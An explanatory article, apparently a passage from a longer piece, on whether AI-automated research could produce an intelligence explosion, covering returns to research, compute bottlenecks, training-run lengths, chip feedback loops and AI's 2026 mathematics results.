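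The standard method may also be biased. The stock of chips grew quickly over the years in the data, and some new methods, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs. Estimates of *r* may therefore count improvements that needed more chips as software gains, and the true value with a fixed stock of chips could be lower. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*. Counting authors could cause errors in either direction, because the count may miss people in neighbouring fields who contributed, or include people who didn't.

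Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and 1 − φ is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings, progress would be ten times as fast, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months.

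This result depends on λ and the current pace of algorithmic progress as well as on *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, the opposite of the losses that λ is supposed to describe. Solving the equation exactly, instead of adding up whole doublings, gives 15 months. With the same *r*, that becomes 21 months if λ is 1 and 42 months if λ is 0.5. If algorithms also improve only threefold a year, so that the first doubling takes about 7.6 months, the time rises to nearly six years. The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the first speed-up, which would shorten all of these times.

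### A worked example

Suppose algorithms are improving threefold a year when AI takes over the research, which immediately becomes five times as fast. Suppose also that λ is 1 and the stock of chips stays fixed. How long would software efficiency take to double ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level? That is about half as many doublings as effective compute went through between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At today's pace, ten doublings would take 6.3 years.

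| r | Time for ten doublings | Pace at the end, compared with today's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 4.4 months | 133 times as fast |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 16 times as fast |
| 1.0 | 15 months | 5 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 7.9 years | a quarter as fast |

When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. The first takes less than two months and the tenth more than two years. In the first year, research makes about 2.6 years' worth of progress at today's pace. By the twentieth month, just over half of the ten doublings are complete and research has slowed to today's pace. It keeps slowing after that. Progress therefore stalls for years without a spike in difficulty, since ideas get harder to find at a steady rate throughout.

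A bigger initial speed-up helps, but the gain still fades. If research starts out ten times as fast, the first year brings 3.7 years' worth of progress, and all ten doublings still take almost four years.

The AI researchers in this example start out five times as fast but still need longer than the 6.3 years that today's pace would take, because today's pace depends on companies adding researchers and chips every year, and the example adds no chips. If the computing that runs the AI researchers tripled every year, ten doublings would take about 2.1 years, even with *r* at 0.7. Twenty doublings would take 4.7 years if the computing kept tripling, but 161 years if it never increased. So an *r* below 1 produces a very long stall only if the supply of chips also stops growing or grows slowly.

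The example is also sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.3 and *r* keeps the same values, the times for ten doublings become 10, 13, 15 and 24 months. When λ is low, extra researchers add little to the pace, so a growing workforce accelerates progress less. But for *r* to stay the same, ideas must also become harder to find at a slower rate, so progress fades less too. An estimate of *r* alone therefore isn't enough to estimate how long the passage would take.

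### Harder ideas and uneven progress

The usual argument against an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others published evidence that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady. Lambert makes a related argument by quoting the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake", Allen's term for his belief that progress gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence. Allen cited the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900.

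This evidence is good, but it does not settle whether *r* is above or below 1. The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder, through φ, and the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. Chip researchers, for example, found progress harder and harder and needed a rapidly growing research effort, but chips improved much faster than that effort grew. Davidson and colleagues put *r* for chip technology at about 5 when they count all research inputs, and about 3 for human thinking alone. Falling patents per person are also compatible with an *r* above 1, because a larger population can more than make up for each person inventing less.

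A better objection is that the equation treats AI software as one thing that improves evenly. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI that helps with only part of the work could cause a "growth spurt" that then fades. As with Amdahl's law, the part that AI can't improve limits the total gain. If that part uses half of the computing in a training run, AI can never cut the run's computing by more than half. Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the possible efficiency, better code can at most double it.

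Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making an existing model cheaper to run, and less where checking takes more, as in designing new architectures. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's training code is impressive, but it is the kind of result that takes few resources to check. Several such gains in a row could look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then run out.

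### Can the feedback run away?

In the equation, software quality becomes infinite on a definite date for any *r* above 1. In the worked example, this happens after 4.6 months if *r* is 1.9 and after about 13 months if it is 1.2. Hardly anyone who uses these models believes this would happen, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that much of the problem comes from treating feedback as instantaneous. In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In reality, AI has to make an improvement, put it into a new or updated system, and start again with that system. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, however short, only a limited number of loops can happen in any finite period, so software quality cannot become infinite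 in that period, no matter how much each loop adds.

Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed after two years. The researchers are programs running on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Speed becomes infinite only because each generation takes half as long as the last, without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

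Ord instead expects growth to start at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. This removes the infinity but doesn't make the passage to superintelligence slow. Ord points out that AI research at a steady ten times human speed would still deliver a decade of human-speed progress every year. The fastest results in the worked example look doubtful, though, because with *r* at 1.9, ten doublings take 4.4 months, and Chan and colleagues say that a single training run can now take three months or more.

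The levelling off in Ord's pattern is the part that matters for a possible stall. Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion could hit much sooner than the limits of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would end. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible design of some other kind. The training data might lack what AI needs to learn certain skills. The first AI to start the process might have weaknesses that it could not overcome. If progress levelled off below superintelligence for one of these reasons, a burst of improvement would be followed by a stall. The equation and the estimates of *r* can't be used to locate these ceilings, because in a simple power law diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it.

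Most of these models also leave out gains in ability and describe only gains in efficiency. A thousandfold gain in efficiency can mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, which Ord calls a "labour explosion", but superintelligence requires better researchers. Chan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that gains in ability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. The assumption may be too cautious, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Ord also thinks efficiency models give something like a lower bound, because AI could always work on making itself more intelligent instead.

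### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. With a return to research of 1, finding that much extra efficiency takes roughly 15% more research effort. For the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

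The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey published in 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

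Even 9% is probably too high, because it is based on the staff's own impression of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues call very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9 rather than 1, the threshold would be about 8%, and the reported fourfold gain would be just enough to meet it. An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the next point may add more than the last.

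Two researchers who worked on the paper call the calculation "very loose" in a piece for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Companies are using AI more to do research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values the work, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result.

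At least one measure of AI progress has sped up. METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, that length initially doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. AI's contribution to research may be part of the reason, but companies were also adding staff, chips and money throughout, and nobody has separated the effects. Ord adds that task length could in principle grow without limit while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, because the measure covers only certain kinds of computer work.

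Ord also warns against reading too much into any threshold. Whether growth runs away depends on feedback throughout AI's improvement, and any measurement covers only a small part of it. If AI companies passed the 15% mark next year, that would be evidence that progress had begun to accelerate on its own, but the companies still wouldn't know whether the acceleration would last long enough to reach superintelligence.

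## Could scarce chips, or the time experiments take, hold progress up?

People who build AI usually have to test their ideas. They train one model with the new method and one without it, and compare the results. That takes chips and time. Once AI can do the research, a company could have a thousand times as many researchers but hardly any more chips, so most of the new researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

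Mowshowitz's point about coincidence doesn't apply to this kind of delay. A chip shortage would start to matter just as AI became able to do most jobs, because that is when research labour would become cheap. This would be true even if research problems got no harder.

### How well can researchers replace chips?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, written σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, so a lack of one limits how much more of the other can help, just as a restaurant with one oven soon gains nothing from hiring more cooks.

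Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add computing power to the growth equation from the previous section:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is research compute, the computing power a company spends on experiments, and *L* is research labour, human and AI together. *F* combines them into a single amount of research effort, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. When σ is 1, the second formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

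If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the outcome depends on σ. If σ is above 1, research effort can grow without limit, and progress accelerates under the same condition as before, an *r* above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only part of the effort grows. If σ is below 1, effort has an upper limit, and progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning that better software made further improvements easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

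Tom Davidson calculates several possible ceilings on the pace of progress in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He gives compute and labour equal weight and treats research effort as the pace of progress. The table uses the same assumptions, and its middle columns show what finite numbers of researchers would achieve. An AI company that used a tenth of its chips to run AI researchers might have roughly a thousand times as many researchers as today.

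| Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers | Pace with a million times as many | Highest possible pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

(All paces are multiples of today's.)

Economists' estimates of the elasticity in other industries imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. For US manufacturing the elasticity is about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about 6 times. These figures also depend on the equal weights. If compute had 70% of the weight, the manufacturing ceiling would be 2.4 times, and if it had 30%, the ceiling would be 20 times.

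Even research at six times today's pace would slow down once effort reached its ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and nothing would make up for it. In the previous section's worked example, AI made research five times as fast, and with an *r* of 1.2 software efficiency doubled ten times in nine months. Suppose instead that scarce chips limit research effort to five times today's level, and that this limit rises only as fast as the supply of research compute.

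| Supply of research compute | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- |
| No limit on effort from compute | 9 months |
| Triples every year | 4 years |
| Doubles every year | 5.6 years |
| Never grows | 70 years |

With a fixed stock of chips, research falls back to today's pace in less than a year, after fewer than three doublings. So progress can take years even if *r* is above 1 and difficulty never spikes. If the chip supply grows, progress is faster than the table suggests, because new chips also allow larger models. By the end of the ten doublings, the new chips would have increased effective compute another 50- to 80-fold.

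### What the spending of four laboratories shows

The elasticity for AI research therefore matters a great deal, and Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure it. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 observations in all. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do, its choices reveal the elasticity:

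ln(K ÷ L) = σ · ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here *w* is a researcher's pay and *r* is the price of computing, not the returns to research effort. The elasticity is the slope of the line that relates compute per person to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, so *L* is the number of staff.

The main estimate is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by using far more of it per person. On this estimate, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips quite easily.

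Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because experiments may need to grow with the leading models if a result from a tiny model may be a poor guide to a huge one. Instead of raw computing power, they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could do. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments of that size would not speed up progress.

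This small change reverses the result because it reverses the price trend. A unit of computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they seem to have been choosing it over staff, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

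Random error doesn't explain the gap. Even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate is about 2.4 standard errors above 1 and the second about 2.6 below it. They also varied the sample and the method:

| Check | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
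| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for other causes, using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say all the checks give similar results. That is true of the right-hand column, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.89 means that chips would eventually limit the pace of research, though with equal weights the ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace.

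The biggest weakness is the data on research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make its estimate badly wrong. Using the ratio also puts the same data series on both sides of the regression, so the very close fit isn't much evidence that the model is right.

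They admit other problems too. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The data cover only four companies, and much of the variation comes from all four scaling up training over time. Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, might have pushed up both pay and the use of computing. The formula is a simplification and treats all researchers as equally good.

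Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how a much larger model will perform. If small tests are reliable at a thousandth of the computing a full-sized test needs, researchers can run a thousand of them in place of one full-sized test.

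Whitfill and Wu include this gain in their model and show that a fixed gain doesn't affect whether progress can accelerate. Running a thousand tests with the compute previously needed for one is a large but one-off benefit. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the tests they needed kept shrinking relative to the models they were building.

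Some evidence suggests that small tests can mislead. For example, Anthropic's agents got a result with weak supervisors that did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Researchers who had tested the transformer only on tiny models might also have underrated it, because its gains at that scale are small.

A large AI workforce could also think much longer about which ideas to test, design the tests more carefully and stop them early if they were going badly. The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. Estimates from manufacturing leave this effect out because they measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not better ones.

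Davidson's best reply is that experiments need less computing as software improves. If better software halves the computing a model needs, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, and the shortage the objection relies on may never develop. But this assumes that an experiment on a model of fixed ability stays useful. If experiments have to keep up with the best models, better software makes both the experiments and the full training runs more efficient, but the company can still run only the same number of frontier-sized tests.

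Davidson argues from history that frontier-sized tests can't be essential. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at zero the extra researchers that companies hired could not have compensated for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because the extra researchers could then have compensated for some of the missing experiments. Much of the progress in algorithms may also have depended on the same growth in training runs that made frontier-sized tests scarcer.

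Estimates from manufacturing are also a poor guide to research that AI has taken over. They usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. Companies would also have time to adapt, and estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. He expects the elasticity to be between about 0.83 and 1, and scarce compute to matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. The table of ceilings only partly supports this. With a thousand times as many researchers, an elasticity of 0.83 already cuts the pace to a third of what it would be with an elasticity of 1.

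Even so, Davidson puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 10% to 40%. His definition is demanding because it requires effective training compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new chips. Effective training compute grew by more than that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but this took about four years and came mostly from more computing power. So even if no explosion meets his definition, superintelligence could still arrive fairly soon.

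Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think Whitfill and Wu's results suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that fast. AI companies could help settle this by publishing how they divide research spending among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, and how often results from small models hold up in large ones. Outsiders now have to guess from a single reported ratio.

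### Training runs and the calendar

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A very long run may be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. It projects that companies will reach this limit around 2027 if current trends continue.

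Suppose superintelligence is ten generations of models beyond job-automating AI, and each generation has to finish training before work on the next can start. Getting there would take two and a half years if each generation trained for three months, and seven and a half years if each trained for nine. Nobody knows how many generations it would really take, and there would be fewer if AI researchers made each step larger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of cycle, and in its model the length of each cycle limits progress once research itself is fast enough.

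But companies can improve the model they have without waiting for a new one, by training it further on particular skills or giving it better software for using tools. AI researchers could make such changes while the next model was still in training, and use the improved version in their own work. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around the limit but say it is unclear how far it can go.

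Companies can also make training shorter. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, so the computing needed to train a given model falls tenfold in about two years. If research went ten times as fast, that would take two and a half months, after which a company could repeat a three-month run in nine days on the same chips. The new model would be no better than the old one, because the company would have used the whole gain to shorten the run. A company that wanted both better models and shorter runs would have to divide the gain between them.

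Training time is therefore more likely to stretch the transition from months to a year or two than to cause a long stall by itself. It could cause a longer delay if superintelligence needed many generations of models, each with a full-length training run, and if improvements to existing models soon ran out. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold research back.

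### What if AI also helps to make chips?

So far we have assumed that the number of chips stays fixed or grows at a set rate. But AI that could do most jobs could also design chips, plan factories and run power stations. That would add two feedback loops to the one in software. Better chip designs give more computing power for the same money, and more factories make more chips. In both loops, the extra computing power runs more AI workers, who can improve chips and build factories faster.

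In their earlier paper on whether automated research would accelerate, Davidson and colleagues judged these loops stronger than the one in software. They estimated the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

Feedback loops that would each fade alone can also sustain each other. Suppose that each doubling of all the research ever done produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Neither field could keep accelerating by itself, because both numbers are below 1. But the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is enough for progress to accelerate. More chips also allow more experiments, which eases the shortage that might otherwise limit software research.

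In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a model of the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

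They also ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, which in practice means that it would accelerate enormously in that time. This supports Mowshowitz's view that automation would lead to an explosion, and superintelligence could arrive well before the six years are up. But it could also take most of that time, so the simulation is compatible with Sully's guess that superintelligence is a lot further along than AGI.

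Five per cent is a low figure for AI that can do most jobs. If companies used it widely, the loops would be stronger and six years might be too long. But companies outside the AI industry might adopt it slowly, and then 5% could be realistic for the first few years.

The software loop can also work much faster than the hardware loops. A company can start using better software almost immediately, while making better chips, or more of them, usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference separates the two groups described in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People who expect a fast takeoff base their view on the software loop and imagine an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who expect a slower one base theirs mainly on chips and robots, and imagine a gradual acceleration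 over 5 to 20 years.

According to 80,000 Hours, production of AI chips roughly doubles each year, and leading AI companies increase their total computing power three- to fourfold a year. If research compute kept growing at the lower of those rates, the worked example with scarce chips would take about four years. Job-automating AI would give companies strong reasons to expand computing power faster, because a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a skilled employee.

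Past investment in chips has also brought large gains. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. But those gains took forty years, so they don't show that a sudden, large increase in investment would produce chips within a year or two.

Larger computing projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of computing, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. A company could keep individual training runs growing quickly for a while by giving them a larger share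 of its chips, but that would leave fewer for experiments.

Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in computing will probably continue to the end of the decade. It lists a shortage of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation. A shortage in any part of the supply chain could be enough, because a chip is useless without memory, a data center and power.

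Whether AI could relieve such shortages depends on whether it can do physical work. AI that does only office work could improve a factory's design and speed up the paperwork, but people would still have to build the factory, though robots could eventually do that too. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make the economy grow by 30% a year. At that rate, which is far faster than any large economy grows today, output would still take almost nine years to grow tenfold.

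## Does progress slow once AI has learned what humans can teach it?

More chips and faster researchers would help much less if AI ran out of things to learn. Language models get most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote, so AI might improve quickly while it can still copy people, then slow down once it has caught up. This is the best reason to expect a spike in difficulty near the human level.

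### The limit of imitation

A language model explains physics by producing what a person might have written, so the models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 were getting closer to a fixed target. If AI could only imitate, progress should slow as models approached the best human writing, and it would be a mistake to extend the earlier trend far beyond that level. Human ability has no special importance in most other technologies. Trains, for example, kept getting faster after they reached the speed of a runner, and many people assume that AI will likewise pass human level as quickly as it approaches it.

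The text that models learn from includes the work of leading experts, which is well above what most jobs require, so imitation could take AI some way past the point of doing most jobs. Predicting text perfectly would take more than human ability, because predicting the results section of a paper requires predicting how the experiment turned out. But models can learn only from text that exists, and most descriptions of radically new technology are fiction, so training a model only to predict text does little to make it describe real technology of that kind correctly.

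But AI companies no longer rely on imitation alone. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. Much of the computing in these later stages goes into reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

A model tries a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts, and the model tries again. If the task is to write code, the marking program can run the code and test it. If the task is a proof, the program can check each step. The program can mark an attempt without being able to solve the problem itself, so the model can keep improving after it has become better than every human teacher.

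Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns from those successes. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a steady supply of problems slightly harder than those the model can already solve.

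Games provide such a supply, because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go without showing it any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

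Chess programs show no sign of having improved more slowly after they reached the human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957, when it played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800. The best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, at 2902, and reached 3558 by 2020. The gain was about 43 points a year up to the level of the best humans and about 47 points a year beyond it, though the 1957 rating is poorly sourced.

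Chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman. Professional players start at a rating of about 2200, and at 43 points a year, a program would take 16 years to get from there to 2902. So even with steady progress, it can take a long time to get from ordinary professional ability to the very top.

Other games took decades too. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the same progress in Go at more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) found that programs playing that video game took about 21 years to get from beginner to a high professional level. But AI Impacts (2020) also lists a much faster case, in which image classifiers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

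Recent models have quickly crossed much of the range of human ability in technical and scientific subjects. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* compares their test scores with people's and estimates that they passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach the top performers in October 2027, though there is little data on how well people do on these tests. Progress differs by type of skill. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but about level with skilled generalists at working through tasks on their own. Human experts are still ahead on "fluid intelligence".

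Humans did the research that improved the chess and Go programs. If AI did the research and made progress ten times as fast, a 16-year gap would take less than two years to cross. The record of games therefore gives some support for expecting a wide gap between ordinary and superhuman ability, but it can't show how long crossing that gap would take if AI did the research.

The record is also some evidence against another reason to expect a slowdown near the human level, which is that humans are the ones doing AI research. A commenter raised this idea in an online discussion of the philosopher David Chalmers's essay "The Singularity". By the same reasoning, Martians might find their own AI research slowing down as their systems approached the Martian level, though that level would have no significance for anyone else. But people built chess programs that play far better than they do, and progress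 continued at the same pace. Once AI contributed to the research, the researchers' level of ability would also rise.

The commenter did not think a long stall was likely either, and gave less than a 20% chance that the best AI would stay at roughly human level for at least 50 years. But builders might struggle to improve AI once they could no longer tell which of two systems was better. Chess programmers never had this problem because they could have two systems play each other and see which won.

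### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is harder than chess for a machine to search, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the equations can break down, together with a version in Lean. The Week's *Proof* reports that 10,000 agents produced it in 88 hours.

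If AI can prove something no person has proved, it is not limited to what it learned from human text. OpenAI claims such a proof, but its origin is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent months on the problem, say the proof took from their unpublished work, which also used an OpenAI model. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the proof is much weaker evidence that AI can go beyond what people have taught it.

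A second release is harder to explain that way, because it covers hundreds of problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. If each group settles about one problem, the model got a result on roughly one problem in eleven. Some of the results are major. One is related to the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

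Outside checking has gone slowly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes where things stood after a further announcement on October 26:

| Result | What OpenAI published | State of outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes | Paper and Lean proof | The Lean proof differs from the paper, but is probably sound |
| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in a small space | The model's output | Experts are starting to work through it |
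| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast algorithms can be | The model's output | Experts are starting to work through it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics | Nothing yet of a 1,147-page proof | Five physicists are deciding what to do with it |

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A computer can check that a formal proof follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check that it proves what the paper describes.

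Even allowing for some errors, the results are strong evidence against a general limit at the human level. Models that began by imitating people have apparently answered questions that specialists could not. But mathematicians had already posed the problems, and proofs are easier to check than almost any other difficult work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks on which AI has passed human experts since 2023 as bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate, which most research is not.

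### Would there be enough data on research?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that AI might learn most jobs and still be poor at research. If AI needs ten times as much data as a person to learn a skill, companies could still collect enough for most of the economy, for example by recording large numbers of doctors performing operations. But nobody has a large library of similar problems for original research or philosophy. Because research is rarer than most jobs, the data would run short just after AI had learned most jobs, which is where Mowshowitz thinks a stall would be a coincidence.

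The commenter also noted that AI would need reinforcement learning to get smarter than people, which seemed harder than imitation and was used less by companies at the time. Another commenter replied that researchers could use AI's mediocre answers to search for better reinforcement learning methods, and then use those methods to design better AI. Improvement would continue, with smaller gains each time, until computing power and data ran short. After that, progress would depend on how fast robots could build more chips and collect more data.

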